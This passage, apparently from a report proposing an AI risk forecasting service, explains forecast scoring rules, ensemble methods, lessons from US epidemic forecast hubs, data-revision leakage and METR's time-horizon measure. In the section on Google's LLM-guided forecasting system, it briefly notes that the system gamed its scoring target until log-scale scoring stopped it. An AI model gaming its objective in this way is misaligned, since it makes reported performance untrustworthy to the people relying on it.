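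Many AI targets are quantities, such as the number of incidents in a quarter or the length of task that the best model can complete. A forecaster can give a probability for every possible value, usually as a cumulative distribution P(z), the probability that the number will be z or less. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) adds up a Brier score for every threshold z:

CRPS = ∫ (P(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

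Here y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 when the outcome is at or below the threshold z and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives equal probability to 2, 4 and 6, and the outcome is 5. Between 2 and 4, the forecast probability of being at or below each threshold is 1/3 and the indicator is 0, so this stretch adds 2 × (1/3)² = 0.22. Between 4 and 5, the probability is 2/3 and the indicator is still 0, which adds (2/3)² = 0.44. Between 5 and 6, the probability is still 2/3 but the indicator is 1, which adds (2/3 − 1)² = 0.11. The total is 0.78. A forecast of the single number 4 would score 1, because the CRPS of a single number is its distance from the outcome.

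Often forecasters give only a range. The *interval score* of a range from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 10 to the score, and lower scores are better. If the outcome is 8, a forecaster who gave a range of 2 to 6 scores 4 + 10 × 2 = 24, while one who gave 1 to 9 scores 8. If the outcome is 5, they score 4 and 8, so the narrower range scores better.

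The factor of 10 makes the score proper. Raising the top of the range by one unit always adds a penalty of 1, and it removes a penalty of 10 if the outcome lies above the new top. This improves the expected score as long as the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of an outcome above the range, so the best top is the point with exactly 10% of the probability above it. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range contains 80% of the probability.

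The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines several such ranges with the median m, the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of:

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum over the K ranges of (α/2) × interval score] / (K + ½)

For an outcome of 8, a forecast with a median of 4 and the single range 2 to 6 has a WIS of (2 + 0.1 × 24) / 1.5 = 2.93. A forecast with a median of 5 and the range 1 to 9 has a WIS of 1.53. With many evenly spaced ranges, the WIS approaches the CRPS. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, calls the WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, where hubs collect a median and 11 ranges from each team. The WIS can also be split into parts for the width of the ranges, forecasting too low and forecasting too high. In the first example, about nine tenths of the 2.93 comes from forecasting too low, so the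 forecaster can see what to fix.

The logarithmic score and the weighted interval score (WIS) can rank forecasts differently, as an example from Bracher and colleagues shows. Two forecasts of the hospital beds needed have averages of 60 and 80, the second with a slightly narrower spread, and 190 patients then arrive. The forecast of 60 gets the better logarithmic score because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The forecast of 80 gets the better WIS because more of it lay closer to 190. A hospital that prepared the number of beds each forecast gave a 5% chance of exceeding would also have done better with the forecast of 80, which would have led it to prepare 128 beds rather than 118. Bracher and colleagues think the logarithmic score may suit better where one badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

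Bracher and colleagues warn, with long lead times in mind, that targets with larger errors can dominate an average score. AI forecasts would have the same problem with a quantity that doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizon has done. A 20% error on a 40-hour horizon would be penalized eight times as heavily as a 20% error on a 5-hour one. A service could avoid this by forecasting and scoring the logarithm of the time horizon, so that equal percentage errors receive equal penalties.

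### Why combining forecasts helps, and when it doesn't

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts combined into one. The members may be 50 runs of a weather model or the entries of 30 research teams. For single numbers, and for probabilities scored by squared error, an exact identity shows what averaging does:

squared error of the mean = mean squared error of the members − variance of the members

If the forecasts are again 2, 4 and 6 and the outcome is 5, the members' squared errors are 9, 1 and 1, which average 3.67. The forecasts' squared distances from their mean of 4 are 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.67. The squared error of the mean is 1, which equals 3.67 − 2.67.

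Because a variance is never negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. The mean can do worse than the best member, but nobody knows beforehand which member that will be. The gain from averaging comes entirely from disagreement among the members. If the forecasts were 3, 4 and 5 and the outcome were 9, averaging would reduce the squared error only from 25.67 to 25, because the members would all have made nearly the same mistake.

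When forecasters share part of their error, adding more of them soon helps very little. If each error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation r, the mean of n unbiased forecasts has an expected squared error of s² × (r + (1 − r)/n). Averaging 20 forecasts cuts this to 0.05 s² if the errors are independent, but only to 0.525 s² if r is 0.5, and no number of forecasts could then bring it below 0.5 s². Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that most machine-learned weather models were trained on ERA5, so an ensemble drawn from several of them may lack the diversity of an ensemble of climate models. People forecasting AI who all extrapolate the same chart of benchmark results have the same problem. Their agreement would look like confidence, so a service should find out what its members rely on before giving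 weight to how many of them agree.

One absurd entry can also badly distort the mean. If three forecasters enter 2, 4 and 6 and a fourth types 600 by mistake, the mean is 153 and the median is 5. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub received such entries, caused by software errors, wrong assumptions or glitches in the reported data, and switched from a mean to a median in July 2020 (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*).

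Past scores can be a poor guide to which forecasters deserve more weight. Some COVID-19 teams moved between the best and the worst within a few weeks. Ray and colleagues found that an equally weighted median was a good choice under these conditions, and that weights helped where some teams had a stable record. They also stress that anyone testing a weighting scheme must use the data as they stood when each forecast was made, because later revisions can change which forecaster looks best. The hub introduced weights for its forecasts of deaths in November 2021, after a year and a half of operation. This suggests that an AI risk service should start with a plain median and test weights in the background. However, a median also ignores a lone forecaster who is right about a sudden break with the trend.

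There are also two ways to average whole distributions. If one forecaster is sure an AI milestone is two to four years away and another is sure it is ten to twelve years away, averaging the ends of their ranges gives six to eight years, a period that both rule out. Averaging their probabilities instead gives half the probability to each forecaster's range. The COVID-19 hub combined the ends of ranges, which works well when teams disagree mildly about next week's deaths. Averaging the probabilities is safer on questions that divide AI forecasters into camps, because it keeps the disagreement visible.

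### Testing an ensemble

If an ensemble represents the uncertainty well, the outcome should behave like one more member. A *rank histogram* tests this. For each forecast, the service sorts the members from lowest to highest and records where the outcome falls among them. With three members, there are four possible places (below all of them, in either of the two gaps, or above all of them), and over many forecasts the outcome should land in each about a quarter of the time. A U shape, with too many outcomes at the two ends, means the members are too close together and the ensemble is overconfident. A dome means they are too spread out, and a slope means the ensemble is biased.

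Another test compares spread with error. If the outcome behaves like another member of the ensemble, the squared error of the mean of n members should on average equal 1 + 1/n times their variance (calculated by dividing by n − 1). For members of 2, 4 and 6, the variance is 4, so the expected squared error is about 5.3. A single forecast may miss by any amount, but if many forecasts with that spread averaged a squared error of 20, users would be right to distrust them.

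A forecast can pass both tests and still contain no more information than an almanac. For example, if the forecast for next 10 July consists of 50 July days drawn at random from past years, the rank histogram will be flat (as long as the climate is stable) and the spread will match the error. Gneiting and Raftery therefore describe the aim of forecasting as making the distribution as sharp, or concentrated, as calibration allows.

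They also show by simulation why a service needs a proper score as well as a count of how often outcomes fall inside its ranges. They generated 100,000 outcomes from a process whose uncertainty varies from step to step, and compared three methods of setting a 95% range. All three ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The narrowest had an average width of 3.79 and an interval score of 10.64. The range taken from the true distribution was wider, at 4.00, but had a better (lower) score of 9.55. The narrowest range had a smaller average width because it shrank to a single point when the uncertainty was greatest. The third range ignored the current state of the process and scored 16.09.

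### How a blurred forecast can win

Machine-learned weather models have drawn attention to an old weakness of squared error, which can favor a forecast of weather that cannot happen. Suppose a storm will strike one of two towns, each equally likely, and bring winds 10 units above normal there. A forecast that puts the storm in one town is perfect half the time. The other half, it is off by 10 units in both towns and its squared errors add up to 200, so it averages 100. A forecast of 5 units in both towns always gets a better (lower) score of 50.

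Bonavita and Geer separate the two effects geometrically. They measure how far the forecast reproduces the actual departure from normal, and call the shortfall information error. Whatever the forecast contains that has nothing to do with the actual departure is noise error. The two add up to the whole:

(total error)² = (information error)² + (noise error)²

Smoothing a forecast reduces the noise error and increases the information error, so the total error can fall even as the forecast becomes less informative. The mean of a weather ensemble improves mainly by reducing noise in this way. Bonavita and Geer propose counting a fall in total error as an improvement only if the information error has not risen.

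Bröcker and colleagues note that machine-learned models tend to smooth their forecasts more as the lead time grows. When Storm Ciarán reached Britain and France in November 2023, such models generally predicted its track correctly but not the strength of its winds. Newer models that produce ensembles smooth very little. Bröcker and colleagues also ask whether it is circular to train a model on one scoring rule and judge it by the same one, and they leave the question open. They are more definite that sellers of forecasts can choose the measure, variable and period that make their forecasts look good, and that most test periods have covered a few years at best.

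The storm problem also arises when someone forecasting AI risk expects either no break-ins next quarter or a wave of 20, with equal chances. Under squared error, their best single-number forecast is 10, which they think will almost certainly not happen. Asking for a distribution and scoring it with the CRPS lets them report both possibilities and their probabilities.

### The forecaster's dilemma

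Asking who saw a disaster coming is a poor way to judge forecasters because it ignores false alarms. In 1884, Finley forecast a tornado on 28 of the 51 occasions when one came. Someone who forecast a tornado in every district, every time, would have caught all 51, but their forecasts would have been useless.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that probability forecasts have the same problem. In its simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and luck, with luck making up two thirds of the variance. The ideal forecaster knows the predictable part exactly and states the right distribution. The "extremist" shifts that distribution upwards by 2.5 units. Over all 10,000 cases, the ideal forecaster has a CRPS of 0.46 and the extremist 2.05. When only the highest 5% of outcomes count, the extremist does better, with 0.79 against the ideal forecaster's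 0.96.

The ideal forecaster loses because the highest outcomes are mostly those raised by luck, which nobody could have forecast. When those cases are selected afterwards, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have been too low in most of them. The effect shrinks as luck matters less, and in the simulation it disappears when the predictable part of the outcome is large enough. The exact quarter in which an AI agent does serious damage probably depends a good deal on luck, so AI forecasters should expect the dilemma to affect them fully.

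Checking forecasts only after a catastrophe also gives forecasters good reason to exaggerate the danger, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out, because nobody will look at the forecast if nothing happens. Those who don't exaggerate can face severe consequences. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison for involuntary manslaughter. In 2015 the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

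Sorting cases by the forecast avoids the trap. A service can take every occasion on which it gave more than a 20% chance of a serious incident and see how often one followed, because a calibrated forecaster passes that test. If users care mostly about extremes, a service can also use a weighted version of the CRPS:

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) × (P(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

The weight w(z) depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so every case still counts, including those with no extreme event, and the score stays proper. When all the weight is on thresholds above the 95th percentile, the extremist in the simulation scores 0.575 and the ideal forecaster scores 0.018.

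On extremes alone, a forecaster who knows only the long-run average and gives the same distribution every time scores 0.019, barely different from a forecaster with perfect knowledge of everything predictable. Over the whole range, the two score 0.57 and 0.46 respectively. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasters. An AI forecasting service that wanted to learn quickly which of its methods work would do best to judge them on all their forecasts, and to publish the weighted scores beside the ordinary ones for readers who care mainly about the worst cases.

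## Epidemic forecast hubs, and how pandemic forecasts failed

Forecasters can be compared fairly by their scores only if they have answered the same question by the same date. In the early 2010s, influenza modellers rarely did this. Rebecca Borchering of CDC said in a talk, summarized in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, that many forecasting models existed, but most teams published their results months or years after the season, and they predicted different things and measured accuracy in different ways. Health officials therefore could not compare the models' accuracy during the season.

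CDC responded with an open contest, now called FluSight, for the 2013–14 season. Each week from autumn to mid-May, teams forecast the timing, intensity and short-term course of flu-like illness nationally and in ten health regions, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. The contest has run every season since, except 2020–21, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the usual winter viruses.

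In early April 2020, the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub on the same principles. By May 2022 it had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

### How a hub works

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules of a forecast hub that fixed its targets in advance. For California, the target was the number of COVID-19 deaths reported in the state from Sunday to Saturday, one to four weeks ahead, as counted by Johns Hopkins University. Teams could use any data and any method, but their forecasts were all scored against the same count.

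Teams submitted forecasts by a weekly deadline. A team that found a bug in its code could replace its forecast later, but had to state in the public record that the new version used only data available before the deadline. About 6% of the forecast files in the evaluation arrived or changed more than a day late.

Each forecast consisted of 23 *quantiles*, each a value that the outcome had a stated chance of not exceeding. For example, a team whose 5% quantile was 300 deaths and whose 95% quantile was 900 was giving a 90% chance to a number between 300 and 900. Because all teams used the same 23 levels, the hub could score and combine their forecasts automatically.

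The hub also entered a simple forecast as the baseline. Its median for each of the next four weeks was last week's number, and its ranges came from the size of past week-to-week changes. The hub combined the teams' forecasts into an ensemble by taking the median of their values at each quantile. CDC published the ensemble every week, and anyone could download the individual forecasts. For influenza, Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group publishes running scores of the competing models during the season in *Recent scores* (2026).

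The same format would work for AI targets that are quantities, such as quarterly incident counts.

### What the scores showed

Cramer and colleagues scored 28 models of COVID-19 deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021, including only models that had submitted forecasts in at least 60% of those weeks. Mathis, Webber and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, did the same for weekly hospital admissions with influenza. The table shows the main results for forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Its first column of figures leaves out the baseline and the hub's ensemble, and "error" is the weighted interval score.

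| Target | Models that beat the baseline | Ensemble's error (baseline = 1) | Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 17 of 26 | 0.61 | 90% |
| Flu admissions, 2021–22 | 5 of 21 | 0.82 | 86% |
| Flu admissions, 2022–23 | 11 of 16 | 0.77 | 81% |

In the first influenza season, three quarters of the teams would have done better by repeating the previous week's number. Nobody would have known this without a baseline for comparison. Early results from an AI forecasting service are likely to be similar.

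The ensemble of death forecasts ranked in the top half more than three quarters of the time and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, although it was the single best forecast less often than any other model. A user who picked one favourite model would have been unlikely to do as well. The most accurate influenza model of 2022–23 had been less accurate than the baseline the winter before.

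Forecasts of deaths became less accurate at longer lead times, but so did the baseline, which predicted no change. Its average error almost doubled, from 35.8 at one week ahead to 70.1 at four, and the number of models that beat it rose from 11 to 19. Skill relative to a baseline can therefore increase with lead time even as accuracy falls, which is encouraging for the idea that AI forecasts can beat a baseline early enough to be useful. An AI service would need a harder baseline, though, such as a continuation of the trend. Epidemics rise and fall, so "no change" is a fair guess about next week, but almost any forecaster could beat it on a quantity that keeps growing.

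The two teams that forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states made errors 2.9 to 4 times as large at that range as at one week, mainly because they underestimated the possibility that deaths would increase.

The ensemble did much worse in some weeks than all these averages suggest. In late November 2022, as influenza admissions rose sharply, its 95% ranges for the following week contained the outcome in only 29% of states and territories. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the lowest figure that season was 15%. Mathis and colleagues name only one model whose ranges contained more than 80% of outcomes throughout that season's rise and peak. It relied on human judgement and had too few submitted forecasts to qualify for the full evaluation.

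### Why deaths were easier to forecast than cases

Case forecasts would have been more useful to officials than death forecasts, since infections usually appear in case reports first. The hub began collecting case forecasts in July 2020, and they did badly. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of them. Only seven of 22 models beat the baseline for states. In the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges. This was true even of the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts in November 2020.

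Most teams forecast too few cases while cases were rising and too many while they were falling. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common for weeks when the wave was peaking. During rapid change, the baseline outperformed most teams because its forecast ranges were wider, even though by design it never predicts a rise or a fall.

CDC stopped posting the case forecasts in December 2021. The last set it published had the worst scores of the period, as Omicron drove cases outside the forecasts' 95% ranges in most places at every lead time.

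Forecasters of COVID-19 deaths had an advantage over forecasters of cases, because reported cases gave advance notice of deaths. Someone who will die in three weeks has often tested positive already, so a model can take this week's cases, multiply by the share of recent cases that ended in death, and shift the result a few weeks. Almost all the models of deaths used case data. French forecasts of hospital admissions, which also used local case reports, did well too. Nothing in ordinary public-health data gives similar notice of cases. Data from searches, medical claims and online surveys improved case forecasts only modestly, and wastewater data gave mixed results.

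An AI forecasting service should therefore first ask what observable signs come before a proposed target. Harm from AI agents may be preceded by test results showing that agents can cause it. Those test results have fewer public precursors, so forecasting capabilities may be more like forecasting cases. The case forecasts also suggest reporting scores separately for periods of rapid change, since a good annual average could hide a failure in the month that mattered most. The service should also decide in advance how poor a record would make it withdraw a forecast. For example, it could suspend any target for which its 95% ranges have missed half the outcomes for two quarters in a row.

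The most accurate case forecasts came from a team called LNQ, which beat the ensemble on nearly every measure and had well-calibrated ranges. The team combined three machine-learning models and adjusted their weights by hand each week. It stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues could not tell which part of its method explained its success, because the hub had required only a brief description. An AI hub could ask for the code, or at least for extra versions of each forecast, each leaving out one main part of the method.

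### Testing on data that nobody had yet

Hospitals report late and then correct their figures. On one of CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* pages, more than 30 jurisdictions had fewer than 80% of their hospitals reporting for the latest week. The low early count can mislead someone forecasting in real time, but someone who tests a new method on the corrected figures a year later never faces the problem. *Twitter improves influenza forecasting* had already criticized earlier studies for testing their models on revised data.

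The mistake can still get past careful researchers. Aygün and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, had a Google system write its own forecasting programs for COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season. Its average score was 11% better than that of CDC's ensemble, 25.9 against 29.1, and the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026. But Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained the forecasts and sorted them by how much the last data point had later changed:

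| Later change in the last data point | Google system's error (CDC ensemble = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0–1% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 0.69 |

Where the data had barely changed, the system and the CDC ensemble performed equally well. Nine of the 1,430 state-week combinations accounted for a fifth of the total difference in performance, and unreliable early figures had clearly made the ensemble's forecasts worse in those nine. Bracher and Funk still call it impressive that the system matched the ensemble.

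AI forecasts would be open to the same error, because evaluators correct test scores when they find faulty questions and incident registers add cases months later. A language model tested on last year's questions may also have been trained on the answers, which is a worse version of the error. An AI service should save a dated copy of its data with every round of forecasts and rank newcomers only on forecasts they submitted before the outcome.

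### One model with too much authority

In late March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, published projections of COVID-19 deaths in every US state. White House officials cited them, and for some weeks they were the country's best-known forecasts. IHME first projected about 81,000 US deaths over four months, and on 8 April lowered this to about 60,000 by early August. US deaths passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 by early August.

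The early model fitted a bell-shaped curve to the deaths rather than simulating how people infect one another. It drew on places where the epidemic had already peaked and assumed that social distancing would continue. A bell curve falls as quickly as it rises, but in much of the United States deaths declined slowly. The stated ranges were also far too narrow. *Learning as we go* (Marchant, Samia and colleagues, 2020) found that the next day's deaths fell outside the model's 95% ranges as much as 70% of the time.

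IHME soon changed its method. Cramer and colleagues found that a later IHME model had 21% less error than the baseline over the 79 weeks. But its 95% ranges contained only 59% of the outcomes, so a hospital that planned for the top of the range would still often have been underprepared.

Officials in March 2020 had no scored alternative because the hub did not yet exist. When its evaluation period began in late April, it had only four models of weekly deaths. By 2021 it had forecasts from about 41 models each week. An AI forecasting service should recruit many forecasters before anyone urgently needs them, because one model, such as Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors, can still dominate the field. The service could make the ensemble its headline forecast and print each member's past coverage next to its current numbers.

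### Projections read as forecasts

In March 2020 a group at Imperial College London estimated that about 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. People did a great deal to slow it, so that condition was never met, but critics later cited the number as a failed prediction.

The hub tried to avoid this confusion by asking for unconditional forecasts, which account for everything that might happen, including policy changes. Cramer and colleagues admit that most teams instead assumed, openly or by default, that policies and behaviour would follow a particular course. Only seven of the 28 models included an explicit assumption that behaviour such as social distancing would change over the forecast period.

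A team can turn projections into a forecast if it is willing to say how likely each assumption is. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a serious incident next quarter is 10% if an AI company keeps its agents away from customers' computers and 40% if it gives them access, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will give them access. The unconditional forecast is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40% = 19%

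The hub would score the 19%. The 10% and 40% are projections, and only the one whose condition came true can be checked. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* describes how modellers have traditionally offered projections when human choices drive the outcome, as in epidemics and fisheries. Epidemiologists now run a separate hub for projections. An AI service that published both forecasts and projections would do well to keep them on separate pages and state each projection's condition in the same sentence as its number, since journalists will copy that sentence.

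### Google Flu Trends

Clinical and laboratory reports of disease lag events by weeks or months, according to *Deceptiveness of internet data for disease surveillance* (Priedhorsky, Osthus and colleagues, 2017), so faster sources are appealing. In 2008 Google began estimating current influenza from people's searches. The service "failed spectacularly" on the 2013 outbreak, according to Communications of the ACM.

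Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) analysed the failure in *The Parable of Google Flu*. From August 2011, Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and at one point they were more than double the CDC's figure for the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Extrapolating from the CDC's three-week-old data would have been more accurate.

Google fitted its model to the link between searches and illness during one period, and the link later changed. Bit by Bit's *Forecasting and nowcasting* says this happened because people search differently when they are afraid, as they were in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, and because Google kept changing its search engine. For instance, when the site began suggesting related searches, more people could search for flu terms even if no more of them were ill.

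Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with the delayed CDC data gave a smaller error than either alone, so searches did contain information. The trouble came from not regularly correcting the estimates against the CDC data. An AI service would be tempted to use news reports in the same way because they are quick to collect, but they would probably rise with public interest in AI even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The service could use news reports to estimate the current month's incidents if it rechecked how the two were related whenever a slower, more careful count arrived, but it should not use them to resolve forecasts.

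### When the data stop or change

FluSight's original target was the percentage of outpatient visits for flu-like illness. After 2020 that number was hard to interpret, because people's reasons for going to the doctor had changed and COVID-19 causes the same symptoms. In 2021–22 CDC switched the target to hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza, using a reporting system the government had built during the pandemic.

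The new target was better, but it had almost no history, and hospitals did not have to report it until 2 February 2022. Reported admissions then rose both because influenza was increasing and because more hospitals were reporting. Mathis and colleagues started their evaluation only after two weeks of mandatory reporting. Because the target changed, *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (2026) scores the first six of its ten seasons with one measure and the last four with another.

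Other data sources ended or were interrupted. Johns Hopkins, whose counts the COVID-19 hub had used to score its forecasts, stopped collecting data in March 2023. Hospitals were no longer required to report admissions after the end of April 2024, until the requirement returned that November. The definition of a COVID-19 case differed between states and changed over time, and a growing number of people tested themselves at home and were never counted. Lopez and colleagues found that excluding weeks with revised or anomalous data made little difference to their results, so poor data do not explain away the failure of the case forecasts.

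Because AI benchmarks saturate quickly, an AI service should expect to lose its targets more often than FluSight has. For every target, it could name a replacement source in advance and run the old and new measurements side by side for a while, so that forecasters can learn how to convert one into the other. It could also secure the reporting by contract or law, since mandatory reporting made the influenza data good enough to forecast.

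### "Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed"

"Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed", by John Ioannidis, Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner, first appeared online in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in August 2020. They blamed the failure on poor data, wrong assumptions, estimates that changed widely with small changes in the inputs, a lack of transparency, groupthink and selective reporting. They also objected that forecasters considered only COVID-19, although the decisions based on their forecasts, especially lockdowns, harmed health in other ways and hurt the economy.

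The hub's organisers have a good answer to the charge that forecasting failed, at least for deaths up to four weeks ahead. Cramer and colleagues show that over a year and a half the ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline and was nearly calibrated. Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner wrote after only a few months of forecasts. Many of those forecasts came from single models predicting months ahead, and these often did fail.

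For cases, the critics were closer to the truth than the hub's first year suggested. Lopez and colleagues, several of whom helped to run the hub, conclude that even the best forecasts of cases were unreliable in key phases. Cramer and colleagues concede that the ensemble's death forecasts were also less accurate than they would have liked at key moments. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the target and the lead time, so a single verdict on all forecasting is of little use. The same will be true of AI, where someone could show skill in forecasting next quarter's test scores and have none in forecasting the date of AGI.

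The two sides agree on more than the title suggests. Ioannidis and his co-authors wanted forecasters to state whole distributions and users to keep re-examining models based on their past performance, and a hub does both. No scoring rule can address their complaint that the harms of lockdowns were neglected, because even a perfectly accurate forecast of deaths leaves out the harm done by the measures that prevent them.

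### Why epidemics are harder to forecast than weather

*Epidemic forecasting is messier than weather forecasting* (Moran et al., 2016) notes that both fields must combine incomplete measurements in a model and convey how uncertain the result is. But weather models are based on physics and use data from satellites and stations, while epidemic models depend on how people meet one another, on patchy clinical reports, and on a pathogen that can change while the forecast is running. The paper concludes that human behaviour is one of the fundamental differences that make disease harder to forecast.

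Small changes in behaviour can greatly change how fast an epidemic grows. If each infected person infects R others, the number of new infections is multiplied by Rⁿ after n rounds of transmission. Six rounds took roughly a month for early COVID-19. In that time, new infections grow by a factor of 1.8 if R is 1.1 and 4.8 if R is 1.3. People could raise R from 1.1 to 1.3 by seeing friends a little more often, and forecasters would have little data on the change until cases rose.

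*Epidemic tracking and forecasting* (Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, 2021) reports that for nearly ten years before the pandemic, government forecasting exercises gave behaviour a secondary role at best. It adds that public data do not measure many relevant aspects of behaviour, such as whether people follow official advice, and that modelling behaviour might fail even with such data. *Forecasting Zoonotic Infectious Disease Response to Climate Change* lists funding as a third obstacle, after data and behaviour, and describes a possible future in which billions of sensors upload health data around the world.

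AI resembles an epidemic more than the weather. Its course depends on what companies, regulators and attackers decide, and much of the evidence is late or private. Its growth also compounds. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years, but if it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. A small error in the estimated pace therefore becomes a large error in the forecast level, as it does with R. Infections can double in days, while major AI models usually come out weeks or months apart, so AI forecasters have more time to correct a forecast before the next outcome.

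### The latest season, and forecasters written by AI

In the 2025–26 winter the United States had forecast hubs for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). ACCIDDA, a centre for disease modelling on the Atlantic coast, includes all three hubs' ensemble forecasts in its regional reports. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) also lists a newer influenza hub for metropolitan areas. Europe has had a hub for respiratory illness since 2023.

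Hub forecasts still become less accurate when an epidemic changes rapidly. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) drew on 37 forecasts from 29 groups. Its ensemble predicted between 4,100 and 24,000 US hospital admissions in the last week of February, an almost sixfold range little more than two weeks ahead. CDC warned that accuracy had again dropped during rapid changes that season.

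The most notable entrant was an AI system from Google, a revised version of the one whose earlier results Bracher and Funk had criticized. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of December 10, 2025* (2025) lists Google's team among the contributors. This time the system submitted its forecasts before the outcomes were known, so it could not benefit from later corrections. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that it topped the leaderboards for all three diseases and consistently matched or outperformed the hub ensembles. Nicholas Reich, whose laboratory set up the COVID-19 hub with CDC, is a co-author.

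The system uses a language model to write forecasting programs, scores them on past data, and has the model write new versions of the promising ones. A second automated check makes sure that programs meant to embody a theory of transmission do so. The final forecast combines many such programs. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that scoring on a logarithmic scale stopped the system from gaming its target, which is another reason for an AI service to use logarithms for quantities that grow exponentially.

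One winter is a short record, and Bracher and Funk caution that the relative performance of models can vary greatly over time. Even so, the result means that an AI risk service could have dozens of scored forecasters for every target in its first month, including targets with little history. Human teams took years to fill FluSight with models they build by hand. The Google system coped with RSV, for which data were scarce. The service should still include people and rival AI systems in its ensemble, since programs written by one language model may share its mistakes. It should also record which system wrote each entry so that it can check for shared mistakes.

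## Measuring AI capability so that it can be forecast

Influenza forecasters can score their work because hospitals count admissions every week under one definition. The argument for an AI forecasting service assumes that AI capability is measured in a similar way. A usable capability target needs a fixed method, so that a change in the number reflects a change in the models and not in the test, and a scale that does not run out as models improve. Someone other than the developer must do the measuring and publish each result soon enough for forecasters to learn from it before they predict the next.

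No existing measure meets all four conditions. The two that come closest are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### METR's time horizon

The time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, expresses AI ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent, which is a model plus software that gives it tools, then tries each task six times, and a program checks the results. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

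chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task, 80% for a one-hour task and 20% for a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. An agent's chance of success varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

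The estimated horizons depend on which curve is fitted. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that the fit is very sensitive to how well models do on very easy tasks and tends to be too shallow. In the example above, lowering b from 1 to 0.5 would cut the 80% horizon from an hour to 15 minutes. For recent models, reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

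Multiplying an AI system's time horizon by a given factor is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Anyone who extends the early trend in a straight line is relying on a range where progress was easier.

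### Long tasks are running out

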